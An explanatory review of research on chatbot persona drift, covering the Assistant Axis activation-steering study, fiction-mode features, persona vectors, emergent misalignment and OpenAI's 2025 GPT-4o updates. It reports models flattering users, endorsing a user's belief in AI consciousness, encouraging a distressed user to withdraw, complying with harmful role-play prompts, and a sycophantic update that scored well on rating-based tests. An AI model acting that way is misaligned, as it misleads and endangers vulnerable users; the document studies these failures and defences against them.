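Outsiders could see Claude Opus 4's tendency toward spiritual bliss only in its text. With openly available models, researchers can also record the network's activity as it writes and change that activity without editing the user's messages. Lu and colleagues did both in the study that found chatbots drifting during therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

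### From 275 roles to a persona space

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, each layer passes the next a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Replies by different characters tend to produce different points, and subtracting one point from another gives a direction, or vector.

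To find the directions that separate characters, Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, including editors, accountants and gamers as well as oracles, ghosts and a hive mind. Each role had five instructions telling the model to play it. The researchers combined these with 240 questions, on topics such as people who take credit for others' work, and collected 1,200 replies per role from each of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They collected another 1,200 replies with neutral instructions or none to capture the default Assistant.

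Lu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to classify each reply as playing the role fully, playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it at all. For each role, they averaged the activations from a middle layer over all the tokens in the replies that played it. They averaged full and partial role-playing separately, so a role could have two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total.

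They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Gemma, 4 directions covered 70 percent of the variation among roles, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the space of these role vectors "persona space". Its directions accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations in Assistant replies from a collection of real chats, and much of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the text.

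The first direction was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts, bohemians and leviathans were at the other. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was within 0.03 of the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, it was always at least 0.27 from both ends.

This suggested a simpler measure, which Lu and colleagues named the Assistant Axis:

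v = average activations of the default Assistant − average of the fully played roles

A reply's position on the axis is its projection ⟨h, v⟩, the sum of each number in the reply's activations h multiplied by the corresponding number in v. A high value means the reply resembles the Assistant's. The axis is close but not identical to the first principal component. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

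The position shows how far a model has moved from the Assistant, but not which character it has become. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, so someone has to read the text to tell them apart.

### Pushing models along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of v to the activations at every token:

h ← h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward the Assistant, and a negative α pushes it away. Researchers call this steering, but it is unrelated to user steering because the user's messages stay the same.

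The researchers gave instructions to play 50 ordinary roles, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "What is your name?" Without a push away from the Assistant, Qwen answered the debugger prompt by saying it was Qwen, a language model. With a push, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. With a stronger push, it called itself C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code".

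| Model | Pushed away from the Assistant | Pushed very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman characters | Mystical and theatrical prose |
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly humans with invented lives | More invented lives, then mysticism at the extreme |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Humans and nonhumans about equally | Mystical and theatrical prose |

The mysticism appeared even when the models played people with ordinary jobs. In the role of a statistician, Gemma generated a question about whether language models could taste "the bitter tang of a Type II error". In the role of a planner, Llama normally used the name Ethan Thompson. After a push, its output described pausing to gaze "into the whispers of the cosmos" and gave the name Ka'zion instead.

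In tests with role-play prompts designed to elicit harmful advice, pushing the models toward the Assistant made them comply less often.

Lu and colleagues computed the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then also applied it to the base models. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so the researchers had them complete sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. When steered toward the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and more friendly, helpful people. In both models, steering this way also significantly reduced the number of speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose.

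The contrast between helpful professionals and more fanciful characters seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers repeated the analysis on base Gemma, the first principal component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the one from the post-trained model. This shows that the base model represents the differences between these characters in much the same way. It doesn't show that the base model would write the same characters itself, because the replies it read were written by the post-trained model.

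### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues ran the drift experiment on four kinds of conversation: help with code, help with writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They invented five users for each kind, and Kimi K2 wrote 20 topics per user, which gave 100 conversations of each kind. One user was a perfectionist graduate student who turned to chatbots late at night when no therapist was available. Another was a media artist who treated chats as "collaborative world-building sessions". Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each simulated the users, in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chatbots had no hidden instructions.

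With all three simulated users, the models stayed in or near the Assistant's usual range when they helped with code, and moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Gemma also drifted somewhat when it helped with writing, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Llama moved furthest in philosophical conversations and was steadiest when it helped with writing.

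The same weights thus produced very different positions depending on the topic, as speaker inference predicts. In the texts that models learn from, a person who confesses a fear late at night is more often talking to a friend than to a consultant. The position need not fall gradually. When Lu and colleagues measured drift with the first principal component instead of the axis, some therapy-like and philosophical conversations started low.

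The simulated users were told that they were playing a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior" in another model. Most real users don't have that aim, so they may cause less drift. But the simulated users who asked for help with code had the same instructions, so the instructions don't easily explain why drift differed between topics.

### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues then looked for the cause of the shifts in the user's messages, of which they had about 15,000 for each model. A small separate network converted every message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers fitted a ridge regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of such numbers and keeps the weights small so that they don't merely fit noise:

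position of the next reply = constant + weights · message

A second regression predicted how much the position had changed since the previous reply. R², the share of the variation that a regression accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position, depending on the model, but only 0.10 for the change.

A model's position seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, and much less on where the model was before. If each message moved the model a certain distance from its previous position, the message should predict the change well, but it does not seem to. This favors user steering over self-reinforcement, in which a chatbot becomes more mystical because it has already written like a mystic. It also fits poorly with the simplest form of the worked example, in which each message adds half a bit to a growing total.

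But the user's latest message depends partly on the chatbot's earlier ones. One of the messages that led to low positions begins, "You're still hedging", which only makes sense as a response to something the chatbot said. If a chatbot's reply invites a stranger question, and the question moves the chatbot further away, the regression attributes the whole effect to the question.

The regression also appears to combine all four kinds of conversation, which can produce the same pattern for another reason. Suppose a model's position is about 10 in coding conversations and about −10 in therapy-like ones, with random variation of about 2 from reply to reply. With equal numbers of each, a regression that can only distinguish the two topics will have an R² of 0.96 for the position and close to zero for the change. Both figures would be the same whether the messages or the chatbot's own earlier replies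 were keeping it in place. To separate these two influences, the regression would have to include the previous position as a second predictor, alongside the message.

Mehta and colleagues included the chatbot's own earlier messages when they analyzed real delusional conversations, and found that these had the largest total influence. This doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' result, because Mehta and colleagues studied labels for delusional text, while Lu and colleagues studied a position inside the network. But Lu and colleagues' regression is weaker evidence against self-reinforcement than it appears from the contrast between 0.77 and 0.10.

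A conversation in which the user changed course is more direct evidence for steering. The user first had Qwen play an information broker who dealt in insider trading, and Qwen's position started far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. Enough of these requests returned Qwen to its normal range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts, although it had consistently complied before. Sydney had reacted similarly when Roose asked for help buying a rake.

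### Activation capping

If leaving the Assistant's range causes the trouble, preventing the model from leaving it should help. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which changes the activations only when the position falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and τ is 10, a reply at position 12 stays there, because the difference is 2 and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. For a reply at position 4, the difference is −6, so the formula adds 6v and raises the position to exactly 10. The researchers set τ close to the typical position of the default Assistant. They had to cap several layers at once (8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80) to get a useful effect. This barely affected scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

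In one test conversation, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept objecting ("You're not just pattern matching. I can feel it") and later mentioned that family members were worried. By then Qwen's measured position was far below the normal range, and it replied, "You're touching the edges of something real". It later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

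When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen discussed machine consciousness cautiously, did not endorse the user's theory and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. In a similar test with Llama, a lonely user spoke of leaving the world behind. The uncapped model encouraged this, while the capped one identified it as a sign of serious distress.

The user's messages therefore made Qwen endorse the delusion only if they could also move the model away from the Assistant. This is what weak anchoring would look like inside a network. The repair required no information about delusions or mystics. The result also suggests that Qwen's flattery in this conversation came with the change of character and was not simply how its Assistant persona treats everyone.

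The improvement could have a less specific explanation. The traits closest to the Assistant end of Qwen's axis include "transparent" and "grounded", and those at the other end include "enigmatic" and "dramatic". Keeping a model grounded should calm an excited conversation, whatever caused the excitement. Each capped reply also became part of the context, so the next reply had calmer text to continue.

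### Is the opposite of the Assistant always a mystic?

Three models from three companies turned mystical when the researchers pushed them hard enough. This does not by itself show that all chatbots are pulled toward a mystical character hidden behind the Assistant, or that users met this character when their chatbots drifted in 2025.

However, the mysticism may come from how Lu and colleagues computed the axis. They subtracted the average of their roles from the Assistant, so a push away from the Assistant is a push toward that average and then beyond it. The roles include ghosts, bards, prophets, oracles and leviathans. If the average role is only slightly more poetic than the Assistant, a push of many times the distance between them will exaggerate the poetry. In its account of the research, Anthropic similarly suggests that the models share some behavior at the extreme of "average role-playing".

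The result from the base models has the same weakness. Pushing a base model toward the Assistant also pushes it away from the average of a list that includes prophets. This should reduce talk of spiritual purpose even if base models have no particular inclination toward mysticism.

Lu and colleagues' results depend heavily on the list they used. When they repeated their analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles, the main direction again had a calm, methodical and conscientious end that resembled the Assistant. But the traits at the other end included "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter", which describe an unpleasant person better than an oracle.

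Other lists of roles or personas give different main directions. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) sorted social roles into five levels, from small-scale to large-scale, and the main direction among them followed this order. The default assistant was near the third level in Qwen and near the fourth in Llama, so it wasn't at either extreme. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), the personas included refusal, frustration and a style full of emoji, and the main direction ran between refusal and frustration. Even with the original list of roles, the default Assistant wasn't at either end of the first component in Llama 3.1 70B, which is why Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of averages.

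The axis does not depend on a few unusual roles. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) recomputed it for Qwen 3 32B from 30 randomly chosen roles and 50 of the questions. The new axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original, about the same as between two of the paper's own runs. But a random sample has roughly the same mix of ordinary roles, such as accountant, and fantastical ones, such as ghost, as the full list, so this doesn't test whether the mix matters. Computing the axis only from ordinary human jobs would test that. If a model still became mystical when pushed along that axis, the case that it has a hidden mystical character would be much stronger.

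Yoo and colleagues also estimated which words the axis makes Qwen more or less likely to write. The words at the Assistant end included "recommendations" and "policies", while those at the other end were mostly Chinese literary terms. This suggests that the opposite of Qwen's Assistant is literary writing in general, not only mysticism.

The replies that Lu and colleagues quote from their most strongly pushed models give the same impression. They are full of tapestries, whispers, symphonies and echoes, but lack the spirals and recursion that filled the posts Lopez collected. If GPT-4o had a pull toward the detailed spiral persona, this axis, found in other companies' models, doesn't explain it.

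### A shared mode for fiction

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined this literary mode in more detail using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. A single feature often corresponds to a recognizable idea, such as dogs or formal speech. The paper compared a small model, Gemma 3 4B, in three situations: answering as the Assistant, playing a role and writing a story. The roles were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy.

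Two early features behaved almost like a switch for fiction. One was active in every story and in at least 97 percent of the replies by the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45 percent of the teacher's replies and 4 percent of the Assistant's. The teacher's percentage may be lower than the other characters' because the teacher sounds most like the Assistant. Strengthening the features made the text more literary, while suppressing them made Gemma write like an assistant trying to portray a character. Danilov and colleagues call the state associated with these features "Immersive Simulation Mode".

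Users could trigger this mode without asking for fiction. In ordinary Assistant conversations, the main feature was active in up to 23 percent of replies to stressed messages and 16 percent of replies to angry ones. Strong emotions about the user or the chatbot triggered it more often than emotions about someone else. In some of these replies, the Assistant used stage directions and a theatrical tone. Suppressing the feature restored the Assistant's usual manner.

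This fiction-writing mode reduces the need to explain the behavior by a specific mystic character. An upset user can cause the model to start writing fiction, and the character then comes from the conversation. Steering determines what the fiction is about, but how readily a model enters the mode is learned and varies between models. Gemma entered it immediately in conversations with emotional messages, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Danilov and colleagues suggest that the mode may amplify the despair that Soligo and colleagues found in a larger Gemma model, but they haven't tested this.

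The characters that Gemma played also kept a feature of the Assistant that makes the model validate the user's emotions. It was active in at least 99.5 percent of replies by the Assistant and by all four roles, but almost never in stories. A chatbot with a new name and voice may therefore still reassure the user as the Assistant would. Solara, who told Micky Small about her soulmate, could have been such a character. But the study used small models and replies of only 50 tokens, so it can't show how such a character develops over weeks.

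### Persona vectors and persona features

Lu and colleagues built on the persona vectors that Chen and colleagues had introduced in 2025. A persona vector represents a single trait, such as sycophancy, instead of a whole character. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. A model turns the description into instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and the researchers compare the activations:

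persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

Projecting a reply's activations onto this vector measures how strongly the trait is present. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

Researchers could separate general agreeableness from weak anchoring by tracking the sycophancy vector and the Assistant Axis through the same conversation. If flattery increased while the model was still in the Assistant's usual range, the Assistant itself would be too agreeable. If the flattery began only after the model had left that range, it would belong to the new character. Qwen's conversation about consciousness seems to be of the second kind, but Lu and colleagues tracked only the axis.

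Persona vectors form very early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found them in the base model OLMo 3 after about 0.22 percent of the training text, and vectors from early versions could still change the behavior of the finished chatbot. So post-training doesn't have to create traits such as flattery from nothing. A model can have a vector for flattery without tending to flatter its users, because it must represent flattery to write a flatterer in a novel. Its tendency to flatter depends on how easily an ordinary conversation moves it in that vector's direction.

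Further training can move a model in such a direction permanently. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a chatbot behave badly in unrelated conversations. OpenAI researchers studied this with sparse autoencoders in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they found that the main cause was one "toxic" direction in GPT-4o, and that several directions related to sarcasm also contributed.

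Two papers connect this more closely to the Assistant persona. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared models before and after harmful training and found that features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play strengthened, while those for empathetic language and the assistant's identity weakened. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the relevant directions before the harmful training, then intervened on them to show that they contributed to the result. The training therefore seems to have used a character that the model could already represent.

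Training on one narrow habit makes a particular character more likely everywhere, even though no training example asks for that character. A pull toward a specific character might originate this way, but the character in these experiments is toxic rather than mystical, and researchers produced it deliberately with bad data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) also found that insecure code and bad medical advice don't produce exactly the same direction, so even the toxic character varies with the training data.

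GPT-4o is the model behind most of the spiral personas. If OpenAI found that post-training had strengthened a feature for a mystical, awakened AI, that would be much better evidence of a specific pull toward this character than any collection of Reddit posts. The toxic feature shows that such a search is possible, but not what it would find.

### Other languages and larger models

Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. They suggested repeating the study on frontier and reasoning models, but later work has mostly extended the study in other ways.

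Yoo and colleagues computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, and it was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Random variation can't explain the Swahili result, because two runs in Swahili agreed at 0.89. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62 despite the large amount of Chinese text online. Qwen's developer is Chinese, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Assistant may have an additional component in Chinese, such as stricter rule-following.

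Qwen's default replies in rarer languages were closer to the role-playing end of the English axis. This could mean that the Assistant is less firmly anchored in Swahili than in English, so a Swahili speaker would need less steering to get an improbable persona. The difference could also come partly from measuring one language with another's axis. A cap based on English would alter ordinary replies in all 30 other languages, even when nothing had gone wrong.

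For a larger model, the closest comparison is *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which recorded the activations of a 94-layer version of Qwen3 as it was told to play 1,000 personas. After training on insecure code, the model represented these personas with fewer distinct directions, especially in the layers near the output. This kind of training may therefore also reduce the range of characters a model can tell apart. The paper did not try to reproduce the Assistant Axis.

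*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organizations, including some reasoning models, in long agentic coding sessions, but it used judges' scores of the models' text instead of activations. Some of the models drifted substantially, especially in how they described themselves and in their tone. Drift was strong in some reasoning models and weak in others, and the same was true of the other models. Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models close to the Assistant may therefore hold only for conversations of 15 turns or fewer, or only for certain models.

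In these sessions, compaction (replacing a long context with a shorter version) didn't reliably bring the Assistant back. A single reminder of the intended role largely did, as we would expect if the most recent text influences a model's position most.

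## What happened when training or the product changed

OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times in 2025 while hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. Each change was a natural experiment, because the chatbot changed while most users presumably went on writing as before. If users' messages alone determined which character appeared, new weights should have made little difference.

### GPT-4o from update to update

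The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its 2024 post *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which the company has kept updating. Most of the reports in the last column come from Lopez's survey of Reddit.

| Date | What OpenAI changed | Reports of spiral personas |
|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2025 | Newer training data and more emoji | A trickle of cases, after almost none in 2024 |
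| March 27 | An update meant to make GPT-4o more intuitive and creative | A sudden rise at the very start of April |
| April 10 | Memory of all past chats for Plus and Pro subscribers | The rise had already begun, but some users credited memory |
| April 24–25 | The flattering update | Lopez describes no second jump |
| April 28–29 | A return to the previous version | Users introduced their characters on forums in May |
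| June 3 | A lighter form of the new memory for free users | Posts written entirely by chatbots peaked in June and July |
| August 7 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which soon came back for paying users | A noticeable cooling, though new cases still appeared |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o left ChatGPT for good | A sharp drop in posts, according to TechRepublic |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but Lopez found almost nothing that matched the full pattern before January 2025. People with mystical interests were surely talking to the model in 2024 too, so their interests can't explain the timing. The model or the product may have changed, or people may have found more prompts and stories to copy.

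In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez argues that the March 27 update was the main cause of the rise in cases. Cases had multiplied about three weeks before the flattering update of late April, which many people blamed. Memory also came too late to explain the rise, unless OpenAI had been testing it on users beforehand, and Lopez doubts such a test would have been large enough. Lopez dates the flattering update to April 28, the day OpenAI began to withdraw it, but the difference of a few days doesn't affect the argument.

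A delay of several days fits users' reports that their chatbot took about that long to change. This makes the match with the March update suggestive, but OpenAI made changes so often that a jump on a random date could easily have come soon after one. Twenty-six of the 91 days between January 29 and April 29 fell within a week after one of the four changes in the table.

According to the release notes for the March update, early testers thought GPT-4o had become better at understanding the implied intent behind their prompts, especially in creative and collaborative tasks. This might be how the update worked, since a model that infers more from each message needs fewer messages to arrive at a character. If so, the update would have made users' steering more effective without favoring mystical characters. The notes also mention fewer emoji, which is odd because the characters the update supposedly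 released used many of them. But the notes don't describe how OpenAI trained the new version, and they offer testers' impressions rather than measurements.

Users' subscription status could help separate the causes. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that paying users received the March update first and that free users were to get it over the next few weeks. If the update caused the wave, cases should have risen earlier among subscribers. Free users had no memory of their past chats until June, so an awakening on a free account in April can't have depended on that feature. Testing this would require knowing which affected users were paying.

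One of Lopez's cases doesn't fit any change at OpenAI. The man seemed to have used only DeepSeek, whose weights a GPT-4o update could not have altered, but he also started at the beginning of April. He may have copied a prompt from a ChatGPT user, or the timing may be a coincidence.

### What public posts can count

The number of posts depends on how many people have a chatbot with such a character, how many of them post about it and how often they post. Only the first number is relevant to the cause. By June and July, many users were pasting in whatever their chatbot wrote, and posting became much more frequent. Posts could therefore have peaked in those months without any new characters appearing.

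Press coverage complicates the count further. Articles about mystical chatbots began to appear in the spring, which gave readers a reason to try the same thing and people whose chatbots had already taken on such a character a reason to come forward. When moderators of ordinary forums shut down the posts, users founded their own forums, where researchers could find them more easily.

OpenAI, which can see private conversations, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, this would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to detect and that the estimates may change a lot. Neither figure counts personas. A similar week-by-week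 search of 2025 conversations for chatbots that claimed to be awake would date the wave far better than Reddit can.

### How the April update became sycophantic

OpenAI has explained the late April update in unusual detail. In post-training, the company scores replies with several reward signals and reinforces the high-scoring ones. The signals measure, for example, whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it:

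reward = w₁ × signal₁ + w₂ × signal₂ + …

The weights w in this formula set how much each signal counts. (They are not the weights of the network.) Changing them can reverse which reply wins, even if every signal stays the same. Suppose a user claims to have overturned physics. The main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while a signal based on user ratings gives them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent, the honest reply wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If both signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6. (The numbers are invented.)

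OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update that added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

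The model did well on automated tests of its behavior, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The test on users counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would therefore do well on the test, a weakness OpenAI doesn't spell out. A brief trial would also be unlikely to catch a character that takes weeks to develop.

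OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong, and the company changed the hidden instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Agreeableness or a pull toward mystics?

OpenAI's description of the update fits a model that had become more agreeable in general. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The only thing these responses have in common is that they follow the user's mood. Such a model would join an angry user in their anger and act as a disciple to a user who felt chosen.

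Ratings could also push a chatbot toward a particular subject. If enough users gave a thumbs-up to replies about awakening, training could make such replies more likely even for people who had never shown any interest in the subject, because all users share one set of weights. OpenAI hasn't published which replies earned good ratings, so outsiders can't check this.

The update can't have started the wave of cases, because they had multiplied before its release. It was live for less than a week, though it may have pushed some users further, and Tanner's Lumina did appear in late April. OpenAI wrote that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the model probably had a milder form of the tendency before the update.

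The version of GPT-4o that the rollback restored still produced spiral personas. The release notes list no other update to the model's weights between March 27 and April 25, so OpenAI apparently restored the March version, which is the one Lopez suspects. If Lopez is right, the characters should have survived the rollback, and they did.

Micky Small's experience matches this sequence. Solara had been talking to her for weeks before the first failed meeting on April 27, so the character predates the flattering update. Solara was still talking to her when the second meeting failed on May 24, almost four weeks after the rollback. The old conversation could have sustained the character on any version of the model, so Small's case shows only that Solara didn't depend on the late-April weights.

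### Memory changes the context

In April 2025, ChatGPT gained a feature that let it draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations. It could already save individual facts about a user. The new feature changes the model's context but not its weights, so a user's earlier steering can carry over into a new chat.

The worked example with the mystic illustrates the effect. Suppose a user sends 20 messages a day, each worth half a bit of evidence, and starts a new chat every morning. Without memory, the mystic's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 9 percent by each evening, then resets with the new chat. Now suppose memory preserves half of the evidence from the day before.

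| Day | Evidence in the morning | Evidence in the evening | Mystic's probability in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 10 bits | 9% |
| 2 | 5 bits | 15 bits | 77% |
| 3 | 7.5 bits | 17.5 bits | 95% |

On the third morning, the mystic's probability is still below 2 percent, so the chatbot would greet the user in its usual voice. If the mystic appeared later that day, the user might conclude that it had awakened by itself. Real memories would preserve the evidence less completely, but even a partial record could produce a sudden change without any new tendency in the model.

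OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. This fits fairly well with the modest effect Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured when they placed a user profile before a question. Lopez suspects that memory explains why spiral personas and psychosis so often occurred together, although the wave of characters began without it.

According to OpenAI, the April 25 update changed both how GPT-4o responds and when it saves memories, so people who noticed a difference that weekend may have been seeing the effects of new weights, new memories or both. Users can test the effect of memory by sending the same messages on the same day with memory on and then with it turned off, or in a temporary chat that doesn't use it. This would hold the weights constant.

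### GPT-4o leaves twice

The withdrawal in August 2025 was closer to the opposite experiment, because the model changed while users kept their habits, seed prompts and probably their stored memories. Lopez saw a clear cooling afterwards, and some users began to write their own comments again and returned to their earlier interests. This suggests that what users kept was not enough to sustain the characters much as before.

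About half of the seed prompts Lopez tried on GPT-5 still got it to play the character. The new model therefore seems to have lost some of the tendency to do so but not the ability, which we wouldn't expect if user steering were the only cause. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so we can't tell from the fall in posts which tendency had weakened.

OpenAI also reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). An OpenAI employee quoted by CivAI received pleas to bring the model back and thought many "are clearly written by 4o". Users suspected that the restored version was weaker, but no test has confirmed this.

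From September, users who chose GPT-4o didn't always get it. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that OpenAI had started testing a system that could switch individual messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. GPT-4o was therefore most likely to be replaced in the conversations where an improbable persona might develop, which makes later comparisons between GPT-4o and GPT-5 hard to interpret.

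By January 2026, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the model's final retirement. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, far more than Lopez's highest estimate of 10,000. These users had insisted on keeping the model, so spiral personas may have been much more common among them than among ChatGPT users in general.

CivAI reports that about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about the Spiral by March 2026. Lopez counts from August 7, 2025, so the figure covers seven months and both departures. It also lacks a baseline. Many people who post constantly about a new hobby lose interest within seven months, so a fair comparison would follow accounts devoted to another chatbot pastime over the same period.

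The February retirement was not complete either. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers kept it in their custom chatbots until April 3. Still, most people who wanted to talk to GPT-4o could no longer do so in the ordinary app. We would expect the drop in posts if the model sustained the characters, but some users may also have stopped posting because they had lost a companion and had nothing more to report.

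Warmth alone was probably not the cause. OpenAI says that people who liked GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered friendlier styles and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. If a warm tone were enough to produce spiral personas, posts about them should have increased again with these models, but they fell. However, OpenAI had by then also trained its models to handle delusions differently.

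### Safeguards for long conversations

Microsoft had responded to Sydney by limiting the length of conversations, while OpenAI left them long and tried to make the model more reliable. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its rules.

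Since the weights stay fixed during a chat, the training's influence weakens only relative to that of the accumulated context. OpenAI gives an example of another failure, which sounds like speaker inference. A user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this for play and explore the idea with curiosity, which could reinforce it.

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on October 3, 2025, after working with more than 170 clinicians. When experts compared replies to difficult conversations, they found fewer undesired ones from the new version than from GPT-4o:

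| Subject | Reduction compared with GPT-4o | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health problems | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 507 |

The experts agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. In an automated test of mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 percent for the August version of GPT-5 to 92 percent for a later version. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

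The automated test is relevant to personas because a model would fail it by continuing the character already in the context. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that such tests typically use very long conversations in which an older model has already behaved badly. The new model has to answer as though those replies were its own. The improvement is therefore good evidence that changing the weights can help a chatbot resist a bad context, which the retrained Gemma mostly couldn't do once its replies had become deeply despairing. The size of the gain is less certain because OpenAI chose conversations likely to make models fail, so the older version's low score was partly a result of that choice.

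In May 2026, OpenAI added a safeguard that works through the context. A separate model writes short notes about serious warning signs in a user's earlier chats, and ChatGPT can read them later if they become relevant. Stored context thus reminds the chatbot to be careful, whereas ordinary memory might remind it to be Solara. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports these improvements in safe replies from the wider update:

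| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't state whether these are relative increases or percentage points. The update covers self-harm and violence but not delusions, so it might never take effect when a chatbot tells a cheerful user about past lives.

Newer models haven't improved steadily on every measure. OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports tests in which the models held long conversations with simulated users who adapted to their replies. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules in 90.1 percent of its messages about self-harm, compared with 96.7 percent for the version of GPT-5.5 it replaced. OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users. On mental health, the new model scored 98.1 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for the old one.

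A model can score well per message and still fail in many conversations. If each reply had an independent 1.9 percent chance of breaking the rules, about a third of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one violation. Failures are probably concentrated in fewer conversations than that, because one bad reply makes another more likely. The test is also deliberately harder than ordinary use.

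These scores count violations of OpenAI's policies. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi objects that they don't measure whether a reply helps or harms the reader. They also don't measure who seems to be speaking, which mattered when GPT-4o gave sensible advice about frostbite in a mystic's voice.

### Text about AI in the training data

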